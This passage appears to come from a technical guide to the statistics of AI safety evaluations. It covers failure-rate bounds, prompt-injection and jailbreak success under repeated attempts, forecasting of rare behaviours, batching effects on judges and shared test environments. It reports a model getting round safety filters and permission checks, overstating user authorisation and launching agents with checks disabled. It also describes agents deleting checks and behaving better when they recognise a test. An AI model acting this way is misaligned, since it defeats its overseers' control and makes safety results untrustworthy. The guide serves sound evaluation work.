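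A test that requires zero failures also rejects many agents that meet the standard. If the standard is a failure rate below 1%, an agent with a true rate of 0.5% meets it but has about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. An agent would need a true rate of about 0.07% to have an 80% chance of passing.

The bound accounts only for sampling error. In the 16 unsafe trials that *BLINDSPOT* traced, the harm never started before the fifth turn. A thousand clean trials of four turns each would still give a bound of 0.3% for this kind of harm, even though they would end before it could start.

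The upper bound also depends on what the evaluator counts as a trial. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) studies repeated jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. For each combination of model, defence and attack, it uses 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 attempts in total. Where no attempt succeeded, the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gave an interval from 0% to 0% because every resample contained only zeros. The paper instead gives an exact upper bound of 3.6%, based on a sample size of 100 requests. (This is higher than the 2.95% in the table because it is the top of a two-sided interval.) Treating all 10,000 attempts as independent would have given a bound about a hundred times lower, even though they cover only 100 different requests.

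### From a rate to a number of events

The expected number of harmful events is the rate per task times the number of tasks. When even one event would be too many, the chance of at least one is more useful. If an agent causes such harm in one of every million tasks on average, the chance of at least one event over a million tasks is about 63%. A 300-trial test has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of including one.

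Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes behaviour in this range. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that in rare cases the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and in very rare cases it launched other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). A sample of 300 completions would have had at most a 3% chance of including one, while a million could contain up to 100.

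A rate per completion can't be compared directly with a rate per task. If an agent needs 100 completions for each task and misbehaves in 0.01% of completions, it could misbehave in up to 1% of tasks, or in far fewer if the bad completions cluster in the same tasks.

### Why an average rate cannot be extrapolated

Attackers can often try again, so evaluators also want to know how quickly the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time in every scenario and attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, after 100 attempts.

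An attack that always works in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others also has an average success rate of 1%. The share of scenarios in which it has worked at least once stays at 1% however many times the attacker repeats it. In an intermediate case, the attack might succeed 10% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest. That share would then rise from 1% after one attempt to 6.5% after ten, and level off at 10%.

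With k attempts at each scenario, the expected share broken at least once is:

average over scenarios of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Here pᵢ is the success rate per attempt in scenario i. The formula is pass@k with a successful attack counted as a pass. For a given average pᵢ, the result is highest when all scenarios are equally vulnerable and lowest when attacks always succeed in some scenarios and never in the rest. If an evaluator knows only that the average per-attempt rate is 1%, the rate after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 1% to 63%.

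*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes the same calculation for one fixed request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. The paper adds that a judge's false alarms accumulate in the same way.

To narrow the range, evaluators have to attack each scenario several times and record the result of each attempt separately. This is an exception to the advice to spend a fixed budget on as many tasks as possible, because a single attack on each scenario gives no information about what a second attempt would achieve.

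### Measured results at one and many attempts

Most of the published data concern agent hijacking, also called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read. An early example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) published in January 2025. It describes attacks on an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated workplaces and services. The attacker had five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when the team tried each attack 25 times.

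If all the cases had been equally vulnerable, two attempts would have raised the success rate above 80%, and 25 would have succeeded in nearly every case. Some cases evidently resisted almost every attempt. The averages also combine goals of very different severity, and CAISI warns that a low success rate for large-scale data theft is no reason to ignore that risk. CAISI notes that many evaluation frameworks count only a single attempt, but does not attribute this to cost.

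Later figures come from Anthropic's system cards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates from the security firm Gray Swan of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports rates of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200 when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. With the safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

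The card for Fable 5.1 includes results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The last column of the table gives the result expected if every scenario were equally vulnerable.

| Model | One attempt | Many attempts | Expected if all equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
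| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.0% |

The rows come from different tests, so they do not show how much the models have improved. The close match for Fable 5.1 is also no evidence that its scenarios are equally vulnerable, because only five of 7,124 runs were successful attacks, or about 0.07% (the last column uses the unrounded rate). With so few successes and so few attempts per scenario, almost any pattern of vulnerability would fit. A close match after a few attempts can be misleading. For Opus 4.5, assuming equal vulnerability predicts 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%, but the prediction is off by 36 points after 100.

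The card also reports how many scenarios each attack broke, which an average leaves out. In its coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. In its browser test, human experts' attacks were tried ten times in each of 110 scenarios. The results below are for models that reasoned before acting and had no extra protection against hijacking.

| Test and model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Expected if all equally vulnerable |
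|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Browser, Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 26 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 21 |

In the coding test, Fable 5.1 looks three and a half times as vulnerable as Opus 5 when we count successful attempts, but the two are close when we count scenarios with at least one success. The scenario count matters more for a persistent attacker, while the attempt count matters more for someone who gets only one try. On a graphical interface, which model looks safer depends on the measure. Attacks succeeded five times in 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 and twice against Fable 5.1, but Opus 5's five were all in one scenario and Fable 5.1's two were in different ones. Anthropic rightly treats that difference as noise.

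With the strongest safeguards, no browser attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in any of the 110 scenarios. That gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the share of similar scenarios that the same attacks would break within ten attempts. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in an earlier test of 129 scenarios, which gives a bound of 2.3%. Either result is compatible with thousands of vulnerable pages among the many that browser agents visit. The attacks in the 110-scenario test were first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the 2.7% bound does not cover attacks designed for newer models.

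Another zero in the card needs even more care, because a safety filter determined which requests the model answered. In a harder version of the coding test, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and the attacker hijacked none of them. If these were a random sample of requests, the upper bound on the hijacking rate would be 0.1%. But the filter had sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. Nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have handled those requests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for the model's successor, released in November, so these figures are not Anthropic's latest.

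### Forecasting from a small sample

Evaluators who cannot run 30,000 trials can try to extrapolate from fewer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this using each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour. This probability can be above zero even when the model answers the query safely. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling many answers to the query, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

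The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = a × ψ + b

Extending the line gives a predicted score for the riskiest query in 10,000 or 100,000. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that shows the highest values from many different distributions follow one of a few standard patterns.

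Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by a constant factor. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 queries, would shrink it to 2.7 and then 1.8. The evaluator would therefore predict a probability of about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, for the riskiest of 100,000 queries, even without having seen a harmful answer.

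Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries per substance. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been far off, though mostly for probabilities too small to matter much. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test.

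Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. Sampling whole answers takes much more compute, so the team tested forecasts for whole answers on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5 Haiku. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. They were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

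In another experiment, the team gave a model 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions about its role) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method, when no prompt in the test sample had pushed that probability above 50%. Developers would most need a forecast in those cases. Choosing an answer from a list is also very different from carrying out a harmful plan over many steps.

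The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and that the sample is large enough for its ten riskiest queries to show how the extremes behave. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers violate the first assumption. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most about a thousand, because checking forecasts at the scale of a real deployment would have been too expensive. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries but did not test this.

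Applying the method to agents would be expensive. Whether an agent causes harm usually depends on a long series of actions and on what its tools return, so an evaluator can rarely calculate the probability of harm from the model alone and would have to run repeated trials. A hundred trials in each of 1,000 scenarios would cost $1 million at $10 per trial. Only the ten riskiest scenarios affect the fit, so the evaluator could save much of that money by dropping scenarios that look safe in early trials, as Jones and colleagues suggest for queries.

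### Forecasting repeated attempts

Later work addresses the related problem of predicting how many scenarios an attacker will break with more attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates per attempt vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If A(n) is the share of requests broken within n attempts, their estimate for a larger number N is:

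A(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − A(n)] × (n ÷ N)^α

The exponent α comes from the number of successes on each request. When many requests almost never succeed, α is small and the curve rises slowly. For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded at least once after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000.

The method's average error was 1.66 percentage points when it used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th, so an evaluator who tried each attack once would have misjudged which was the greater risk under repeated attempts.

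Two later papers found that this model does not always fit. In the data for *Depth, Not Breadth*, some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many failed all 100 attempts. A single beta distribution could not represent both groups, so the paper added a group with a success rate of exactly zero. This greatly affects extrapolation, because the predicted share of requests that eventually succeed levels off below 100%, whereas a beta distribution alone implies that every request will succeed given enough attempts.

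A hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a request that always fails from one that very rarely succeeds. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of failing all 100 times, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. Forecasts for very persistent attackers therefore depend most on requests that never succeeded in the test, whose success rates are hard to estimate.

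*Escaping Alignment* (2026) made about 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful prompts, using open models of intermediate size, and found that success did not follow a fixed power law like the one in the formula. Some prompts remained unbroken, and the paper reports that resolving them was beyond its "computational capacity". These results are censored, much like agent trials that reach a token cap. Leaving them out made the models look easier to break and would have biased the comparison between models. For one Llama model, the estimated average resistance fell from 2.75 to 2.05 on the paper's scale when they were excluded.

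All of these studies tested chatbots. Their finding that vulnerability varies greatly between cases is the most likely to carry over to agents, since the hijacking tests show the same thing. The exact shape of the curve is much less certain.

### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

An evaluator can search for a rare failure by letting experts or another model refine an attack until it works. This can reveal far more per dollar than random trials. CAISI and AISI developed new attacks on one set of AgentDojo tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. In Anthropic's coding test, longer and more varied training raised the automated attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%, and the number of scenarios it broke from 27 to all 40.

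Both tests used Opus 5, so neither percentage is the model's failure rate against attackers in general. Each measures how often one particular attacker succeeded, and the stronger attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in its test. Anthropic calls the stronger version a stress test and points out that real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and that they risk detection with each attempt. The stronger attacker's result still changes the conclusion about safety, because someone who had seen only the 2.68% could have believed that most attacks would fail however skilled the attacker was.

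Jones and colleagues raise the opposite objection, which is that an optimising search can find failures so rare that they would never come up in practice, and can miss common ones if it looks in the wrong place. If a search through 10,000 contrived versions of the login task turns up 50 in which the agent deletes a check, the resulting 0.5% depends on how the search chose its versions and could be far above or below the rate that customers will experience.

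A search result can contribute to an estimate of the natural rate if the evaluator also knows how often the triggering situation arises:

rate from this situation = how often it arises × how often the agent then fails

Suppose the agent deletes checks in 20% of the search's trials where a check is faulty, and one task in 1,000 in the usage records has a faulty check. Faulty checks would then cause tampering in 0.02% of tasks, or 200 in a million. Measuring the 20% rate to within about eight percentage points takes 100 trials with faulty checks, whereas a random sample of 100 tasks would probably include no faulty checks. The 0.02% estimate covers only tampering caused by faulty checks, so the total rate could be higher.

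Forecasts can also help evaluators decide how to spend their search budget. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap and an expensive model for generating attacks, and used small samples to predict which would find the riskier query for the same money. Their predictions were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were correct 79% of the time.

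The natural rate is the right measure for accidents but a poor guide to deliberate attacks. A failure that occurred once in a million tasks can become common once an attacker learns how to trigger it. Anthropic points out that a single malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it.

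## What changes when many test items share one prompt or conversation?

Grading 25 short items in one prompt can cost less than a fifth as much as grading them separately, because the judge model reads its instructions once instead of 25 times. But the verdict on an item may depend on what else is in the prompt. In tests with small open models, shuffling the items into new batches changed 11–22% of verdicts on ambiguous material, although the judges' overall accuracy barely changed.

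### The saving and the assumption behind it

Suppose a judge reads the final reports of the login-repair agent and decides whether each one discloses any change to the automatic checks. The grading instructions take S = 2,000 tokens and each report takes L = 300. Ignoring the judge's short answers, the cost per report is:

graded alone: S + L = 2,300 tokens

graded in a batch of k = 25: S ÷ k + L = 380 tokens

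Batching saves 83% in this example. An evaluator might likewise pose many scenarios to an agent in one session, to set up the agent's instructions and tool descriptions only once.

Both designs assume that an item's result does not depend on the other items or on the item's position among them. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calls this assumption separability. The way a language model generates text does not guarantee it. When a judge writes its verdict on the twelfth report, it has already read the other 24 and written eleven verdicts.

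### New batches, different verdicts

Xie and Alanwar tested the assumption using five small open-weight models (4–9 billion parameters) as judges. The models did three tasks with 2,000 items each: rating how harmful social-media comments were, grading short answers to science questions, and predicting how many stars a customer had given in a review. Each model graded every item alone and also in batches of 25, using three random divisions of the items into batches.

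The study turned each rating into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a comment was at least insulting to a person. It then counted how many decisions differed between two random divisions. Since any change to a prompt can alter some decisions, the study also measured the effect of trivial changes, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions. The table shows the largest of these effects in brackets.

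| Judge | Harmful comments | Short answers | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6%) | 12.9% (4.7%) | 3.9% (2.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2%) | 11.7% (4.6%) | 3.6% (1.7%) |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0% (4.4%) | 10.7% (4.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
| Granite | 15.7% (5.9%) | 21.7% (8.4%) | 3.5% (2.1%) |
| GLM-4 | 16.2% (6.5%) | 15.6% (8.0%) | 2.9% (1.3%) |

In one example, a student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", and the human grader marked it correct. Qwen3-4B also marked it correct when grading it alone. In three random batches, the model marked it partly correct twice and correct once, with high confidence each time.

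A check against human labels would have missed most of this. Xie and Alanwar measured ranking accuracy as the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, or a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Batching changed ranking accuracy by between −3.3 and +1.0 percentage points.

Accuracy can stay constant while verdicts change because the judge may simply make different mistakes. If a judge is wrong on a share e₁ of items in one set of batches, on e₂ in another, and on e₁₂ in both, then:

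share of verdicts that differ = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

A judge can be 75% accurate both times and still change up to half of its verdicts. No verdicts change if it is wrong on the same 25% of items, and half change if it is wrong on a completely different 25%.

Batching can also change how many items a judge flags. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in batches, while its ranking accuracy rose slightly, from 82.7% to 83.5%. A behaviour evaluation that used the share of flagged items as its rate of harm would have reported over a third less harm after switching to batches. This could change the evaluation's conclusion as well as its score, though the study identifies no safety evaluation where it did. The study gives cost as the usual reason for batching.

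### Order, position and neighbours

Moving an item to a new random batch changes three things at once: which items it shares the prompt with, the order of those neighbours, and the item's own position. Xie and Alanwar separated them by redrawing only some of the three at a time. For Qwen3-8B on harmful comments, the results were:

| What changes | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|
| order of the neighbours | 9.3% |
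| order and the item's position | 12.8% |
| order and which items are neighbours | 13.0% |
| all three | 14.9% |

Redrawing everything changed 14.9% of decisions, and redrawing everything except the choice of neighbours changed 12.8%, so the choice of neighbours accounts for the remaining 2.1 points, or about 14% of the changes. The same calculation gives about 12% for the item's position. The order of the neighbours accounts for 69%, after correcting for the order test using only some positions in the batch. A small remainder comes from the combination of position and neighbours.

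Across the five judges and the two ambiguous tasks, the order of items within a batch explained 62–80% of the changed decisions, while the choice of which other items were in the batch explained at most 14%. An evaluator who only reorders the items within each batch will therefore see most of the effect.

To find out how neighbouring items influence the judge, Xie and Alanwar edited prompts just before it wrote a verdict. Replacing only the judge's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions. Replacing only the text of the neighbouring items changed 9–26%, so both affect the judge's decisions.

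### Why voting removes so little

One remedy is to grade each batch several times with its items in different orders and take the majority verdict for each item. Xie and Alanwar tried this with nine orders. Of the decisions that differed between two random divisions of the items into batches, 52–60% still differed after voting.

Their explanation starts from a hidden score for each item, which produces a "yes" when it exceeds a threshold. Let D be the share of the variation in these scores that comes from the rest of the prompt. If the threshold is at the median score, then:

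share of decisions that differ = arccos(1 − D) ÷ π

This share is 4.5% when D is 1% and 14.4% when D is 10%, so ten times the variance changes only about three times as many decisions. For small D, the share grows with the square root of D, while the loss in ranking accuracy grows in proportion to D. This is another reason that a context effect can change many individual decisions while barely affecting overall accuracy.

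The square root also makes averaging inefficient. Averaging the scores from nine orders divides the variance by nine but the number of changed decisions by only about three, so 34–37% of them would remain. A majority vote would leave 42–45%, because it doesn't use each score's distance from the threshold. The rest of the gap arises because reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it, so the effect of the neighbours remains however many orders are used. Even with unlimited orders, 4.5–8.9% of items would get different verdicts in different batches, according to the fitted model.

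Voting can also use more tokens than batching saved. In the example of the agent's reports, nine passes at 380 tokens per report total 3,420 tokens, compared with 2,300 for grading each report alone.

Grading an item in several completely new batches averages out the influence of its particular neighbours, but not the bias from batching itself. Xie and Alanwar graded every item in 15 independent batches and compared the majority verdict with the verdict on the item alone. The two differed for 8.4–17.8% of items, or 12.6% on average, compared with 16.0% for a single batch. Using 15 batches removed only about a fifth of the disagreement, so most of it is bias relative to separate grading, not variance. Adjusting the threshold so that both methods flagged the same number of items reduced the average only to 10.4%.

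When batched and separate grading disagreed, the batched majority verdict matched the human label more often than the separate verdict did in four of the ten combinations of judge and task. An evaluator therefore cannot treat separate grading as the truth, but grading separately does keep the verdict on one agent from depending on which other agents' reports are in the prompt.

### Larger judges, easier tasks and the case for batching

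The effect was weaker in larger models. For four open models with 14–32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6–15% of decisions on harm and short answers, 4.2–9.1 points more than the trivial changes did. Three of the four flagged 9–17 points fewer harmful comments when grading in batches than when grading one comment at a time. In an earlier test by the same researchers, a closed moderation model changed about 10% of its decisions when it graded comments in batches of 16, compared with under 2% between two runs of identical batches. These judges are all less capable than the leading commercial models, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

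Task difficulty mattered more than model size. New batches changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions about star ratings, which are easy to predict from a review. A judge's confidence was a less reliable guide to whether its verdict would change. On the two harder tasks, verdicts that a judge seemed sure about when grading items alone still changed 6–21% of the time. Smaller batches helped only a little, since even with five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those made when grading each item separately.

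The strongest evidence for batching comes from Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. They had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets that human experts had already labelled, with between one and 1,000 tweets per prompt. Six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with batches of up to 100, and token costs fell by more than 80%. They estimate that classifying 100,000 tweets on four questions would cost about $337 with one tweet and one question per prompt, but under $50 with 25 tweets and all four questions per prompt. However, two small OpenAI models lost 27–36 points of accuracy at the largest batch sizes.

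These results are compatible with the changed verdicts. Pipal and colleagues measured accuracy and shuffled the tweets only once, so they could not see whether a different shuffle would have changed individual labels. Their finding supports batching when a researcher wants average accuracy on short, fairly clear texts. It gives less support for batching when an evaluator must decide whether a particular agent broke a rule, or needs the exact share of harmful results.

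Seeing several items together can even make a judge more accurate. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three models scored the relevance of passages to a search query. One-by-one scoring was competitive when each passage received a single score, but batching did better when the batches were reshuffled and 15 scores were averaged per passage. On a legal search task, moving from one score to an average of 15 raised GPT-4o's score for separating relevant from irrelevant passages from 32% to 41% with one-by-one scoring, and from 30% to 45% with shuffled batches of 30. With 90 passages per batch, the models could barely tell relevant from irrelevant passages near the end of the batch. The models are from 2024, and relevance partly depends on comparison, so a judge of rule-breaking may not benefit in the same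 way.

Some judges treat each item independently. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 small models built to return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and 19 of them answered each question the same way regardless of the other questions in the request. But all the questions in a request were about the same text, which is a milder test than mixing 25 unrelated items.

### Judging one item after another

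An evaluator can also send items to a judge one at a time in a continuing conversation, where the judge sees its earlier verdicts before each new item. *AMEL* ("accumulated message effect on LLM judgments"; Temkit, 2026) tested how such a history affects 12 models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or a forum comment was appropriate. Each item appeared alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers, with "no" making up 10%, 50% or 90% of the answers. With ten repeats of each condition, the experiment took 84,088 calls.

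The model's most common answer differed from the one it gave without a history in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. Models ran at a high temperature, so chance probably explains some of these changes. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as 50, and the effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model's answers already varied. Shortening conversations therefore gives little protection, though the study did not test histories of fewer than five answers.

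Temkit describes the average effect as a drift of about five percentage points towards "no", but the evidence about the direction is inconsistent. Under the paper's formula, the negative score after a history of mostly "no" answers would mean that "no" became less common. In a separate check of two models' token probabilities on code review, every history tested made "yes" more likely. The study is therefore stronger evidence that earlier judgments affect later ones than it is evidence of the direction of that effect.

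A control experiment suggests that the earlier judgments cause the shift, not just the length of the conversation. Temkit replaced 50 earlier judgments with trivia questions, and the shift fell from 30 points to 5 in one model and from 45 to 18 in another. The control covered only 21 items about code.

It is less clear whether a judge drifts as its own history grows. Three models judged 21 items in a row, ordered from clearly good to clearly bad, and the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit attributes the rise to the growing history, but a perfect judge would also have gone from "yes" to "no", and the overall difference from separate grading was not statistically significant. When good and bad items alternated, the answers did shift overall but showed no trend with position. Mixing the order is still sensible because it keeps any drift in the judge from looking like a difference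 between early and late items.

### Several tasks in one agent session

All the evidence so far concerns judges. No published experiment appears to have given agents several dangerous scenarios in one conversation and compared the results with separate trials. An agent also reads its earlier work before acting, so its behavior in one scenario could plausibly depend on the scenarios before it, but this is unproved. It is also unknown how large the effect would be or whether it would make agents look safer.

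The closest direct test is *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026). Sun, Liu and Weng wrote 400 harmful requests for agents with tools such as email, bank accounts and file systems. They gave each request to seven open-weight models, either as the first task in a session or after up to 20 harmless ones, such as checking an account balance. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether the agent did or tried to do something harmful. The table shows the share of requests that four of the seven models handled safely.

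| Model | No earlier tasks | One | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemma4-26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

All seven models became safer, by 9 to 52 percentage points. An evaluator who added a dangerous request to the end of a long session would therefore get a much more reassuring result than one who started a new session for it. An evaluator who reused sessions to save money would face the same effect, although the researchers did not vary the history for that reason.

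Deployed agents often handle several tasks in a session, so an isolated trial is not necessarily more realistic than a shared one. Most safety benchmarks present the dangerous request first, when agents are most vulnerable according to these results. A careful evaluator would place the dangerous task where it would occur in real use, or test it in several positions, rather than leave its position to chance in a shared session.

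Sun and colleagues also found that the earlier requests raised the safety rate more than the agent's replies to them did. Compared with an empty history, adding only the requests raised the rate by 17 points on average, while adding only the replies raised it by 8. The requests were harmless, so the result does not show how a series of harmful requests would affect safety. An agent that has just refused three harmful requests might refuse a fourth more readily, or one that has complied with three might comply again.

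Many scenarios in a row could also make it obvious to the agent that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots a personality questionnaire, varying the number of questions per prompt. When the number rose from one to 20, GPT-4's answers moved towards the socially desirable end of the scale by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. Given five questions, GPT-4 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and announcing the survey in the prompt had about the same effect as asking five questions together. These experiments date from 2023 and tested how models describe their personality, not how they act, but they give evaluators a reason to worry that an agent facing its tenth ethical dilemma in a row will behave better than it would in real use.

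Shared sessions affect error bars as well as averages. CogArena, a set of ten psychology experiments that agents complete in a web browser, has between 16 and 200 trials in each session. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, treat successive trials in a session as dependent and reduce the sample size in some of their tests accordingly. If r is the correlation between each result and the next, the effective number of trials is:

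effective trials = n × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

With a correlation of 0.5, 100 trials in one session provide as much information as 33 independent ones. Adjusting the sample size for this correlation does not correct bias, such as the shift that ordinary tasks caused in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

More trials in the same session are also a poor substitute for more sessions. Fernandez and colleagues tested four models on ten tasks, with ten sessions for each combination of model and task. In 28 of the 40 combinations, the model scored zero on the measure of human-like behaviour in some sessions and above zero in others. Some sessions ended too early to measure anything, so this variation reflects unreliable completion as well as changing behaviour.

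Evaluators could test whether sharing a session affects agents' results by running the same scenarios separately and in shuffled sessions. They would need to repeat both designs, because agents' results also vary between identical runs. If the results differ no more often between two shuffled orders than between two sets of separate trials, and the average rates match across the two designs, sharing a session has had little effect.

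### Keeping items separate at a similar price

For judges, evaluators can usually avoid the problem at little extra cost. Many providers let a user cache a prefix, which means that the system stores the model's processing of the opening part of a prompt and reuses it in later requests. Each request still contains only one item, so the judge never sees the others. According to Xie and Alanwar, Anthropic and recent OpenAI models charge at most a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens. If c is that fraction, the cost per item is:

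graded alone with a cached prefix: c × S + L

With the earlier 2,000-token instructions and 300-token reports, this comes to 500 tokens per report at the normal price, compared with 2,300 without a cache and 380 in an uncached batch of 25. Caching therefore saves 94% as much as batching. Batches can also use the cache, but this only lowers their cost from 380 tokens per report to 308. These figures exclude the judge's answers and the one-time cost of storing the prefix.

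The evaluator must put all shared text before the item, because a cache covers only the part of a prompt that is identical from the beginning. Providers also set a minimum length for caching, from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so very short instructions may not be cached. Someone who runs an open model on their own machines has no such minimum and can reuse the prefix with almost no extra computation.

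The instructions can stay in the cache when each item gets a fresh conversation, although Temkit warns that this means giving up caching. Only the history of earlier items is lost. Separate prompts can be cheaper than one long conversation, because the judge rereads the whole conversation at each turn. For 25 of the reports above, a cached conversation would cost as much as about 23,000 tokens at the normal price, while separate prompts with a cached prefix would cost as much as about 14,000.

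Batching saves little on full agent transcripts because the shared instructions are a small part of the input. If each transcript has 50,000 tokens and the instructions have 2,000, batching 25 transcripts would reduce the input cost by less than 4%, even if the judge could read 1.25 million tokens at once.

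## What changes when trials share machines, files or networks?

When trials share files, accounts or a machine, one agent's work can change another agent's result. Leftover files can reveal an answer or a way to cheat, and an overloaded machine can make unrelated trials fail together. This can raise or lower scores, and running more trials under the same conditions doesn't correct it.

### How one trial affects another

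Evaluators usually run agents in containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and programs. Reusing a container for several trials saves set-up time, and running many containers on one machine saves hardware.

Suppose an evaluator runs the login-repair task 100 times without resetting the website. If the first agent repairs the page, the second finds nothing wrong and passes without doing any work. If the first agent damages the customer database, every later agent may fail. A few wrong passwords in one trial could lock an account that all the others need. A cache, which stores downloaded files for reuse, could give later agents software that the first agent had to find for itself. In a behaviour evaluation, once one agent deletes a check, later agents cannot delete it, so the evaluator would count too few violations.

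Besides introducing these biases, shared machines add variance, because their failures hit many trials at once. Suppose ten machines run ten trials each, and every machine has a 10% chance of running out of memory and ruining all ten of its trials. An agent that would otherwise succeed in 60% of trials will succeed in 54% on average. The average would be the same if each trial crashed independently at the same rate, but the standard error would be 5.0 percentage points instead of 7.3. The design effect is about 2.2, so the 100 trials provide as much information as 46 independent ones.

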